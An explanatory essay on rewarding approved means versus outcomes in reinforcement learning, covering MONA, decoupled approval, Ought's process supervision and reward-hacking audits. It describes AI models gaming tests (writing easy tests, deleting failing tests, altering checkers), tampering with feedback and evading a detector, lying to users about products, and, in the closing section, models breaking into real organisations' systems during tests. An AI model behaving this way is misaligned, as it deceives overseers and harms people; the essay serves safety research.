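# Safety arguments for rewarding approved means instead of outcomes

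## What it means to reward a method rather than a result

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An outcome-based reward measures the result the agent achieves, however it got there. Process-based supervision scores each step of a task by whether it is a good step. Textbooks favour rewarding results, but several proposals in AI safety would instead reward steps that an overseer approves of. The overseer is whichever person, group or machine-assisted reviewer judges the steps. Proponents hope that an agent rewarded this way has no incentive to reach a good score by a route nobody foresaw.

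*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) illustrates the difference with short programming problems, such as deciding whether three side lengths make an isosceles triangle. A language model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the answer a correct program should give, and then wrote the program.

An outcome reward for this task is the share of tests the finished program passes. A step reward for writing the tests comes before any program exists. In the experiment, a second language model read each test and gave it 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of those was true, and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the average of these scores.

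Suppose every triangle in the ten tests is isosceles. Each test is valid and correct, so the test-writing earns full marks. A useless one-line program that always answers "yes" passes all ten, so it earns the full outcome reward too. A more careful overseer would have marked the tests down for leaving out triangles with three different sides. The researchers deliberately kept coverage out of the marking because they wanted to imitate work that an overseer can only partly check. Step rewards still require good judgment, but in marking the steps rather than the outcome.

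### The basic terms and the textbook rule

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, possibly with some chance mixed in. The reward is the single number that follows an action. Most tasks take many steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning does not aim at the next reward but at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t, each R is a reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives third counts for 0.81. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is called "myopic". A value function gives the expected return from a situation, or from a particular action in a situation, provided the agent keeps acting in a given way.

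The triangle task shows why the value function matters so much. The test-writing score carried a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is still a middling programmer whose programs pass seven in ten of a varied set of tests and all of the all-isosceles set. This ignores a deduction for long code, which would only favour the one-line program further. With no discounting, writing the all-isosceles tests has a value of 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, and writing the varied tests has a value of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Both sets earned the same mark when the agent wrote them, so the whole difference comes from the program's later score.

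Training that follows these values will produce an agent that writes easy tests. This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Single-step reward hacking takes only one undesired action, such as writing a program that recognises each test input and prints the stored answer. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps. Writing easy tests is part of a multi-step hack because they earn no more than good tests do unless the agent also writes the one-line program that exploits them, and that program fails against a varied set of tests.

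Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, that the reward should tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A designer who follows this rule has to find a quantity that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, without rewarding a particular route. For a robot in a maze, the usual reward is −1 for every time step before it gets out. Even if the designer is quite sure that following the left-hand wall is a good method, a bonus for doing so would break the rule, since an agent can collect rewards for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal. The designer can still build such knowledge into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of value.

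A reward given at every step can still reward the result rather than the means. In the maze, the agent receives −1 at each step, but the total measures only how long it took to escape, which is part of the result.

### Three choices inside "rewarding the means"

People who propose rewarding means usually want to make more than one change to ordinary training, and each change can be made without the others. A designer chooses what to score, what the scorer may know when scoring, and how far back training carries a reward to earlier actions.

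Training can reward the steps of an attempt or its result, but rewarding steps can mean two things. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines outcome supervision as a single total reward for a whole attempt and process supervision as a separate reward for each step, where the step rewards add up to that total. On this definition, the two differ in how finely they report the same quantity. Safety writers tend to mean something stronger, that a sound step deserves credit whatever comes of it. The difference matters when a solver makes a mistake halfway through a calculation but reaches the right answer by luck, because scoring the result rewards the whole attempt, while an overseer who reads the working would not approve the mistaken step.

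Scoring each step is different from scoring without knowledge of the results, because a step can be scored by what it led to. For example, a developer can let a model continue many times from an intermediate line of reasoning and score that line by how often the model reaches the right answer. Human scores can also depend on results. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton would admit human feedback only where it is based on the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tastes. Someone who rates a cake after eating it is giving an outcome-based reward, unlike someone who rates the recipe.

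The research organisation Ought makes the same distinction using the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on company returns, so that it learns to recommend the trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who examines them with AI tools. The two approaches can also be combined, with people picking the candidate decisions in advance and an opaque predictor of long-term returns choosing among those that look about equally good.

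Researchers already disagree about which of the two is safer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for hindsight. Chatbot users normally rate a conversation before experiencing its consequences, so their rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot can influence. The researchers trained shopping assistants on these immediate ratings, with a larger language model playing the customer. Satisfaction rose throughout training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing counts as 0 and buying a product that lacks the required feature counts as −1. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none were. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

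Farquhar and colleagues want the reverse. They say the overseer's approval must not depend on observing the eventual results of the agent's action, because an early step could then earn approval by setting up a later trick. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since they address different kinds of failure. The false claim about the television is a single-step hack, which a scorer can catch in hindsight. The easy tests are a multi-step hack, and a scorer who looks only at the program's eventual pass rate will rate them highly. Designers ought to decide how much the scorer sees based on which kind of failure they fear more.

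Rewarding a method rather than a result is also a matter of degree. In the discussion under Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Shah recommends that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each click, mainly to avoid silly errors. At the extreme, an overseer who runs the whole attempt in the real world, observes the final reward and turns it into an approval score has rebuilt ordinary reinforcement learning.

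The remaining choice is the optimisation horizon, meaning how many later steps' rewards count when training adjusts a given action. It is easy to overlook because it is part of the training algorithm, not the scores. In the triangle task, with every score unchanged, if training carries the program's reward back to the test-writing, easy tests earn 1.1 against 0.8, so training favours them. If training judges each step on its own reward alone, both options earn 0.1, and nothing pushes the agent towards easy tests. A discount rate between 0 and 1 narrows the gap without closing it. At 0.9, the totals are 1.0 and 0.73. A hard cut-off instead counts rewards within the limit and ignores those beyond it.

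Step rewards by themselves do not shorten the horizon. In the setting of Jia and colleagues, the agent's objective is the total reward over the whole attempt under either kind of supervision. An agent with step rewards and a full horizon has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and, within that process, to find whatever raises the later scores. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving two sets of agents identical step scores and varying only whether training carried rewards backwards. The full-horizon agents learned to write easy tests, and their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that the researchers had held back. The one-step agents did better on the held-back tests, although their training scores were lower. When a reader asked whether the method just meant using process-based feedback only, Shah answered that refusing to carry rewards back in time is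 a "semi-orthogonal axis". The "semi" seems right to me, because an approval score built from complete observed outcomes brings back the long horizon.

An agent trained with a short horizon is judged on one step at a time, so it has no reason to prepare for later steps unless the score itself takes them into account. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call foresight that comes from the score "foresight-via-reward", as opposed to the "foresight-via-optimization" that full-horizon training supplies. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness.

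The table places five common arrangements on the three choices.

| Training method | What is scored | What the scorer may know | How far back training carries the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome training | The result | The observed result | To every earlier step |
| Step rewards with full-horizon training | Each step | Varies: the step as it looks to a reviewer, or results reached from it | To every earlier step |
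| Human ratings of single chatbot replies | One reply | Usually the reply and the conversation so far, before the user acts on it | Not beyond that reply |
| MONA | Each step, including its expected usefulness | A forecast, without later consequences | Not beyond that step, in the basic version |
| Imitation | Each action's match with a demonstrator's | What the demonstrator did | Not at all |

Imitation fits the scheme a little awkwardly because, in its simplest form, it uses no reward. Training makes the demonstrator's action more likely. The demonstrator may have learned from years of successes and failures, but the learner's own results don't affect its training. Imitation also needs people who can do the task, while the other methods need only people who can judge an attempt at it.

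The chatbot row may surprise readers who think of human ratings as the standard example of training on results. *MONA: Three Month Later*, a follow-up post by the MONA team, accepts that the usual practice of having people rate individual replies and training the model to get higher ratings is already short-sighted optimisation of human approval. MONA adds the option of some limited optimisation against a reward from the environment.

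How short-sighted the practice is depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. A reply containing thousands of words of reasoning is therefore one step, and training applies the rating to all of it. A longer reply leaves more room for a hack that an overseer would have to catch within a single step. They advise shrinking the step to the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately.

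## The case for rewarding results alone

An overseer who grades every step needs a view of what makes a step good. The case for rewarding results alone starts from the ways that view can fail. The view may be right only most of the time, in which case a well-trained agent will find the cases where it is wrong, or it may limit the agent to what the overseer already knows.

### A chess player that takes pieces and loses

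The textbook's example is chess, where the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with nothing for any move before the end. Players who capture more material usually win, so a designer might want to reward captures too. The textbook advises against this because the agent might find a way to take its opponent's pieces even if that means losing the game.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 for each point of material captured, on the usual scale where a pawn counts 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9. An agent that takes one knight and then delivers checkmate earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. An agent that takes 30 points of material and then is checkmated earns −1 + 3 = 2, so training on total reward favours the agent that loses.

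Shrinking the bonus helps less than one might expect. The opponent's capturable pieces total 39 points, so at 0.02 a point, capturing all of them earns 0.78, which is too little for a lost game to outscore a draw or a win. But most chess moves have uncertain results. A win scores 2 more than a loss, so (leaving draws aside) each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, the same as the bonus for a pawn. The agent will therefore still give up as much as nine percentage points of winning chance to capture a queen.

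The designer can avoid the problem by adding reward for every rise in the agent's material lead, subtracting the same amount for every fall, and bringing the running total of these bonuses back to zero when the game ends. Without discounting, the bonuses then sum to zero whatever moves the agent plays, so only the game's result affects its total reward. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. People who favour outcome rewards can accept hints of this kind because the agent finishes the game with no net reward for reaching subgoals.

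### Methods the designer does not know

Rewarding captures fails because captures don't reliably lead to winning. Even reliable guidance can hold back an agent that could outperform its designer. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that approval given in advance, which they call "human prejudgement", usually limits performance because the agent gets no credit for strategies the rater underestimates.

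In their historical example, an agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. An agent rewarded for winning the approval of experts at the time would have been rewarded for keeping to their way of thinking.

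The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model on mathematics, coding and logic problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. The researchers skipped the usual first stage, in which a model learns to copy human-written solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. The trained model wrote out at length the checking and second thoughts that written solutions often omit, and its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

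The training procedure shows how a reward can improve a method without describing it. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ, its advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the right answer. Scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An attempt's advantage applies to all its steps, good or bad. Nobody has to know which step mattered, because habits that lead to right answers appear more often in correct attempts and so become more common.

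The model also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek's researchers later added a reward for keeping to one language, even though it slightly reduced performance.

### The bitter lesson and the pull of the final score

Sutton, who also co-wrote the textbook, had already made a broader historical case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses search and learning with far more computation.

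The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who treat the available computing power as fixed have good reason to add human knowledge, but much more power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

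This evidence concerns built-in knowledge in general, and only some of it bears on rewards. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so its victory isn't evidence about what a learning agent should be rewarded for. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep some designed structure, such as convolution, which applies the same operation to every patch of an image. For rewards, the corresponding prediction is that rewarding an agent for using a preferred method will help it early and hold it back later.

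Ought argues for supervising process but accepts much of this. It describes the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", because developers once built vision and language systems from separate, structured components but later turned to end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together to improve one final score. It also calls outcome optimisation an "attractor", meaning a state that systems tend to move towards.

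Ought's example of a question-answering system shows how developers can start to move from rewarding approved means to rewarding results. One network writes search queries, another pulls out relevant passages and a third summarises them, each trained on human examples of its own job. The developers then notice that they could instead train the query-writer to produce whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers. It can still write human-style queries, so if the training works, the ratings should not fall and will probably rise. The same reasoning applies to the other two networks. After a few such improvements, a person can no longer check any component's work separately.

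Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better "according to any one metric", but this doesn't mean the system gets better at things the metric leaves out. Ought also suspects that the leading laboratories prefer outcome-based methods partly from habit and taste, even when those methods work worse. Some of the historical record may therefore reflect where researchers put their effort.

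### Results are often cheaper to check

Verifying a completed Sudoku grid takes 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, while finding the solution can take a long search. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) calls this "asymmetric verification", where checking an answer is far easier than producing one, and notes that developers can build robust rewards for such tasks at fairly low cost. The overseer doesn't need to be able to do the task. *RLVE* (2025) presents such rewards as a way to eventually train models on problems that people cannot easily solve, where human demonstrations are not an option.

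At the scale of training, checking results takes far less work than checking reasoning. DeepSeek's model made 512 attempts at each of 10,400 training steps, more than five million in all, and some were tens of thousands of words or word-fragments long. A simple program can compare that many final answers with an answer key, but no team of people could read all the working. A developer could train another model to read it, but *DeepSeek-R1* rejects learned judges for reasoning tasks, whether they score results or steps, because models had learned to exploit them during long training. A formal proof checker does not have this weakness because it "cannot be flattered", as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it. It checks every line of the finished proof, but not how the agent came up with it.

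The advantage doesn't extend to every task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku with matrix multiplication and factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Code can be harder to check than to write, because a programmer may quickly write something that only a full audit could show to be secure.

Quick checks are also better at finding failures than at confirming success. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a program that fails a test is very probably wrong, while one that passes may still have faults the test doesn't cover.

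### When the measured result is not the real one

Outcome rewards suit chess and Go unusually well because the rules define winning completely and a player confined to legal moves cannot tamper with the scoring. The case for rewarding results alone assumes that every other task is similar, in that the measure captures everything the designer cares about and the agent cannot interfere with it.

Software repair can break both assumptions. An agent receives a fault report, edits the program and earns its reward if a set of tests passes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a collection used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the edited program passed its tests but behaved differently from the genuine repair on a case described in the fault report. A reward based on the tests gives these attempts full credit. Agents can also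 interfere with the measurement. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists deleting the failing tests and altering the checking code among the known shortcuts.

Passing the tests is now a subgoal, like taking pieces in chess, that the agent can achieve without reaching the goal. The argument against rewarding subgoals therefore also applies to outcome rewards whenever the measured outcome is only a proxy for the real one.

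### Repairing the measure

Defenders of outcome rewards accept that a designer's first measure may be wrong. Silver and Sutton propose that the reward should change in response to user feedback. If an agent is maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern should lead to a different reward well before the paperclips use up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for each other and adjust them when someone games the system, and they acknowledge that the approach comes with no guarantee.

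Developers can automate some of the repair. In the hacker-fixer method, one model repeatedly looks for ways to cheat a test suite, and another closes each gap the first one finds. The repaired tests also blocked exploits that others had already documented. But each repair exposed further exploits, and new ones appear with every generation of models. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) shows how much work this can involve. An audit found 3,632 cheating attempts across 409 task environments, 22% of the environments examined, often with several different exploits for the same task.

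Adding tests to close loopholes can introduce new errors. In the coding audit, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for this purpose also rejected the correct solution. The researchers caught these by running every new test on a fix known to be correct. This check requires an existing solution, so it can't be used for problems that nobody has solved.

Another remedy keeps the outcome reward and adds penalties for particular bad actions. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls for people. Such an agent may call outside business hours without spoiling the result, in which case an outcome reward doesn't penalize it. Li and Shi tested penalties on command-line tasks, using a simple program to check each action against fixed rules. An agent trained on outcomes alone broke the rules 3.71 times per attempt, compared with 0.66 times for an agent trained with penalties.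 Their success rates were 12% and 10% respectively, a difference well within the noise. Because both rates were so low, they are weak evidence of how penalties would affect a competent agent's success, although Li and Shi found high success with almost no violations on simpler simulated tasks.

The penalties worked only alongside an outcome reward. Without one, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. A designer can penalise deleting a database but not "failing to make progress", because each rule has to name an action that a program can recognise. Somebody must also have thought of that action in advance.

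Monitoring is meant to catch exploits that the rules miss, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) observes that finding them after the fact takes human experts or model judges, and either may fail. The paper instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can flag any agent that uses them. This measures how readily an agent cheats, but it cannot reveal other loopholes.

All these remedies depend on somebody noticing or foreseeing the fault. Farquhar and colleagues call the usual practice "patching" and object that it works only if the overseer can detect the bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the score may not reveal a fault. A scoring rule reduces many different behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same reward, and training will tend towards whichever is easier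 to produce. In Go, a move that baffles experts can still be trusted if it wins, because winning is the only goal. But when the measure may be faulty, a high score from an unfamiliar strategy could mean either that the agent has discovered something or that it has found a flaw in the measure.

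## The case for supervising each step

Supporters of step supervision want to know in advance why a method should work. A high final score can reflect a discovery or a flaw in the measure, and they would rather not rely on the score to tell which. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, researchers at Ought, made this argument in 2022 with the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had never seen a copy of the telescope unfold in space, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

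### Tasks whose results come too late

Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast of a vaccine's effects until those years have passed, and a developer would need many scored forecasts to train on. Ought sees the same problem in government policy, institutional planning and AI safety research. Other tasks produce results quickly, such as keeping viewers engaged, persuading people in short conversations or designing toxic molecules. If developers can train only on results, AI will improve faster at these tasks than at the ones Ought thinks society most needs help with.

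Ought's main example of a method people can supervise is a literature review for someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer first clarifies the question, including what kind of supplement and what benefits the person hopes for. The reviewer then searches for papers and keeps only those that address a similar question in similar people, are randomised trials or meta-analyses of such trials, and have an acceptably low risk of bias. The reviewer summarises the papers that remain or, if there are none, broadens the question and searches again.

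Ought admits that this is "far from a great process", but an overseer can check any of its steps without waiting to see whether the supplements helped. People can demonstrate or rate each kind of step, and a developer can train a model on those demonstrations and ratings. The hard part is what Ought calls "factored cognition", splitting a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. A model could learn to do the splitting, but if nobody can break a thirty-year forecast into pieces that a person can judge, step supervision loses its advantage on the tasks that motivated it.

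The business adviser described earlier faces the same delay, since the returns on a hire or a product launch may take years to arrive. They also depend on much besides the decision. An adviser trained on returns is rewarded for anything that raises the recorded figure, possibly including creative accounting. One trained on a supervisor's advance judgment can learn from a decision on the day it is made. The mixed version limits the damage its opaque predictor can do, although the predictor can do more damage if the supervisor cannot tell a sound option from a subtly bad one.

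### Components with a known job

Ought's second argument, about safety, starts from the gap between measured and real results. Ought expects that as systems improve, they will put more and more of their effort into raising the measured results. If the easiest way to do that is to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions, they will eventually do so. Supervising each step removes the outcome measure from training, so systems can't game it, although they can still learn to write steps that look better than they are.

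Ought also wants people to understand what each component of a system does, which takes more than dividing the system into parts. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how moves change it, and a third that estimates its value and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to maximise expected reward, so the second network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game, even though the design looks as if a person could inspect it part by part.

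Ought would instead train each component on its own job and limit the amount of computation that nobody can inspect. It worries most about models that hide extensive knowledge from their overseers, on the scale of new branches of science that people can't follow. A component with little computing power and memory has less room for such knowledge. Ought grants that the inside of any neural network is trained on results to some extent, so it aims to keep the opaque parts small.

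Ought suggests that an advanced system could police itself to resist the commercial pull, described in the previous section, towards training everything on the final score. One part might propose adjusting some components to improve overall results, and another part would reject the proposal because the components would no longer have clear roles. A reader commenting on the forum version of Ought's argument asked why the people running such a system would build in that rule when they face strong pressure to optimise for results. The reader thought reuse was a more likely reason for keeping components separate, since a robot-maker can save money by combining a general vision network with a general movement network. Ought concedes that self-policing is much weaker than the pull towards outcomes.

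### Rating each action by itself

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) make a narrower argument about reward tampering, which is interference with the sensors, people or code that produce the reward. They imagine an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many interactions. It may learn to shift the user's preferences towards things that are easier to provide.

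Suppose the user rates each suggestion out of 10. A candid suggestion gets 7, and so do the ten that follow it. A suggestion that nudges the user towards simpler tastes gets only 6, but the next ten get 8 because the user has become easier to please. Training on the total rating favours the nudge by 86 to 77, while training on each suggestion's own rating favours the candid one by 7 to 6.

The assistant might still change the user's tastes by accident. Uesato and colleagues claim only that a nudge earns no reward for this effect, so training does not reinforce it. As with the easy tests, this requires a short optimisation horizon as well as step ratings. In their experiments on school mathematics, they met this condition by treating each step as a separate episode for the model trained on step scores. They regard mathematics as a mild case, since bad working usually leads to a wrong answer,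 whereas manipulating a user can raise reported satisfaction.

A developer could penalise manipulation instead, but that would be another patch, and Uesato and colleagues ask how anyone would detect that an assistant had changed a user's preferences. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. Overseers need to know more to give process feedback. A program can optimise a computer chip's layout for power consumption and area, but rating its individual choices would take detailed knowledge of chip design.

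### Decoupled approval

Rating each action by itself still leaves an opening. If an action takes effect before its rating arrives, it can corrupt that rating, as when an agent presses a button that raises whatever score it is about to receive. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had already proposed a remedy. Their algorithm separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates:

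1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
3. It carries out the first action. The overseer rates the second as a thing to do in the original situation, and the first action may alter this rating before it reaches the agent.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to the rating that arrived. The first action gets no credit or blame.

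In ordinary approval training, the overseer rates the action the agent takes, while in decoupled approval, the overseer rates an action chosen independently of it. Suppose the overseer rates working 1 and tampering 0, tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives, and the agent currently picks each action half the time. Under ordinary approval training, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10. Under decoupled approval, half of all ratings carry the extra 10, regardless of which action is being rated. Ratings therefore average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working leads by 1, as it would if tampering were impossible.

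The general proof uses the same cancellation. Write δ for the overseer's true rating of the action asked about, k, and c for whatever the other action added to it. The term ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The final product separates into factors because the agent drew the two actions independently. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so a bonus that goes equally to every question cannot favour any of them. This leaves the update that untampered ratings would have produced.

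Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
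|---|---|---|
| Rewards, long horizon | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards, long horizon, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, one-step horizon | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, one-step horizon | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing long-horizon rewards with one-step approval produced most of the improvement, before decoupling was added. Agents trained with one-step approval had no incentive to seek out the blocks, but they still tampered when collecting apples brought them close to one. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of agents that gained nothing by moving the blocks. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

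The detector's failure supports the earlier objection to patching. The researchers trained a network to detect tampering, penalised the agent when the network detected it, and ended the episode if the network was confident. The detector caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering an early end.

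The experiment tested decoupled approval with an unusually good overseer, a network trained on the true rewards. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. A message that persuades the overseer to approve of such messages would break this assumption, because it raises the rating for sending them in particular. Decoupling can also make the overseer's job harder, since the overseer has to judge actions that nobody carries out.

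### Keeping consequences out of training

Holden Karnofsky (2022), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar position in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which considers what a cautious AI company could do at short notice. He suggests training some systems to produce plans that look good to people, and rewarding them for the plan whether or not it works. To get more reward, such a system would have to influence a person reading a plan. A system trained on outcomes could manipulate anything in the world that affects the result, so people would have much more to watch.

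The proposal also covers agents that carry out their plans. After exchanging comments with Karnofsky, the researcher Steve Byrnes reconstructed it in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) as a rule that developers should never pass a training signal back through real-world actions and their consequences. His example is an agent that a company has asked to find a cheaper way to make lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance.

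The agent begins by thinking in isolation. It may read a saved copy of the internet, but it cannot communicate with anyone. It then proposes a step, such as listing the existing types of lidar with the cost of their parts, or sending a particular email. Usually the step goes ahead and no training follows. For a small random sample of proposals, the developers pause the agent and audit the step. They rate how reasonable it looks alongside alternatives the agent might have offered, without carrying any of them out. Training then adjusts only the thinking the agent has done since its previous step, and the cycle starts again.

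Suppose the agent sends a supplier a misleading email and wins a discount on lidar. Outcome training would reinforce the email because it won the discount. Under Karnofsky's rule, the discount has no effect on training, and the email can earn credit only if an auditor reads it beforehand and approves. Karnofsky and Byrnes want to prevent a gradual process in which an agent does something slightly harmful, nobody notices, the result improves, and training encourages bolder versions. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky and Soares, another AI safety researcher, agree that ambitious outcome-based training would probably teach a system to avoid harmful acts only where its overseers could catch them.

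Karnofsky claims less for the rule than Ought does for its approach. In the exchange with Byrnes, he says the agent still has plenty of scope to misbehave, but "you are never giving gradient updates toward doing the dastardly stuff" (a gradient update is a single adjustment made during training). He hopes that behaviour nobody reinforces may not develop. The rule is not meant to stop an agent that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its overseers. Byrnes doubts that the rule's protection is worth the lost capability.

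The main difficulty was deciding what the agent may do while it thinks. Byrnes imagined an agent with open internet access at that stage. It hacks a website to read a paid textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, uses the textbook to propose a better first step, and receives a high rating. Training then reinforces the hacking, even though the auditors never see how the step turns out. The example shows that hiding later results from the auditors is not enough if the agent can act on the world before making its proposal. Karnofsky first suggested restricting the agent only while it generates alternatives for an audit. He later accepted Byrnes's version, in which the agent thinks in isolation, with a small simplification.

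### Opaque thinking or reinforced actions

Karnofsky's proposal does not depend on limiting how much opaque thinking an agent does between steps. Byrnes at first assumed that it must, and thinks Ought's proposal may. Karnofsky's rule permits an agent to think for five hours in a way no person can follow and then propose an email, as long as the agent was isolated and any training signal comes from an audit of the unsent email. In Ought's view, developers should be trying to eliminate such long stretches of unreadable computation.

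In other cases, Ought's proposal may be the more permissive one. A lidar project might use a small, well-understood component to pick subject lines for emails to suppliers, trained on how often suppliers reply. Ought could tolerate this, since it expects good results if most systems are largely process-based with "small amounts of outcome-based optimization". Karnofsky's rule excludes it because the training signal depends on how the suppliers react.

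Karnofsky's rule alone leaves a developer exposed to whatever develops during the long periods of thinking, while Ought's approach alone requires the developer to find a way to do difficult work in small, understandable pieces. The tampering argument of Uesato and colleagues is in the same category as Karnofsky's rule because it restricts which effects of an action can earn reward, but not how the agent chooses the action.

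### The break-ins of 2026

Agents have recently pursued an assigned goal by means nobody had approved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. Anthropic's first report, in July, describes the challenge as open-ended, with no prescribed method. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, then entered a security company's database using a password or similar credential from a machine that had installed the software.

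Anthropic found that the models were reckless in pursuing the task and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It attributes this behaviour only partly to rewards, and it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms of the behaviour appeared in 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training, but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging them. In the model from the worst incident, the most common form was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation, which accounted for 42% of flagged episodes. In one example, the model broke an instruction because the grading covered only the final state of a file.

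The evidence about boundary-breaking implicates rewards more directly. Anthropic's models differed widely in how often they tried to escape restricted test environments. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking in training is the main reason. In a simulated attack, none of eight standard models attacked an outside company, while a model deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

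Anthropic also regrets leaving certain training tasks out of the final version of the model in the worst incident. The tasks were impossible to complete legitimately, and a model earned reward only by accepting failure and not trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic left them out partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and now thinks the omission probably made the model's behaviour worse. When it trained a copy from the same midpoint in training with a wider range of such tasks, biased reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

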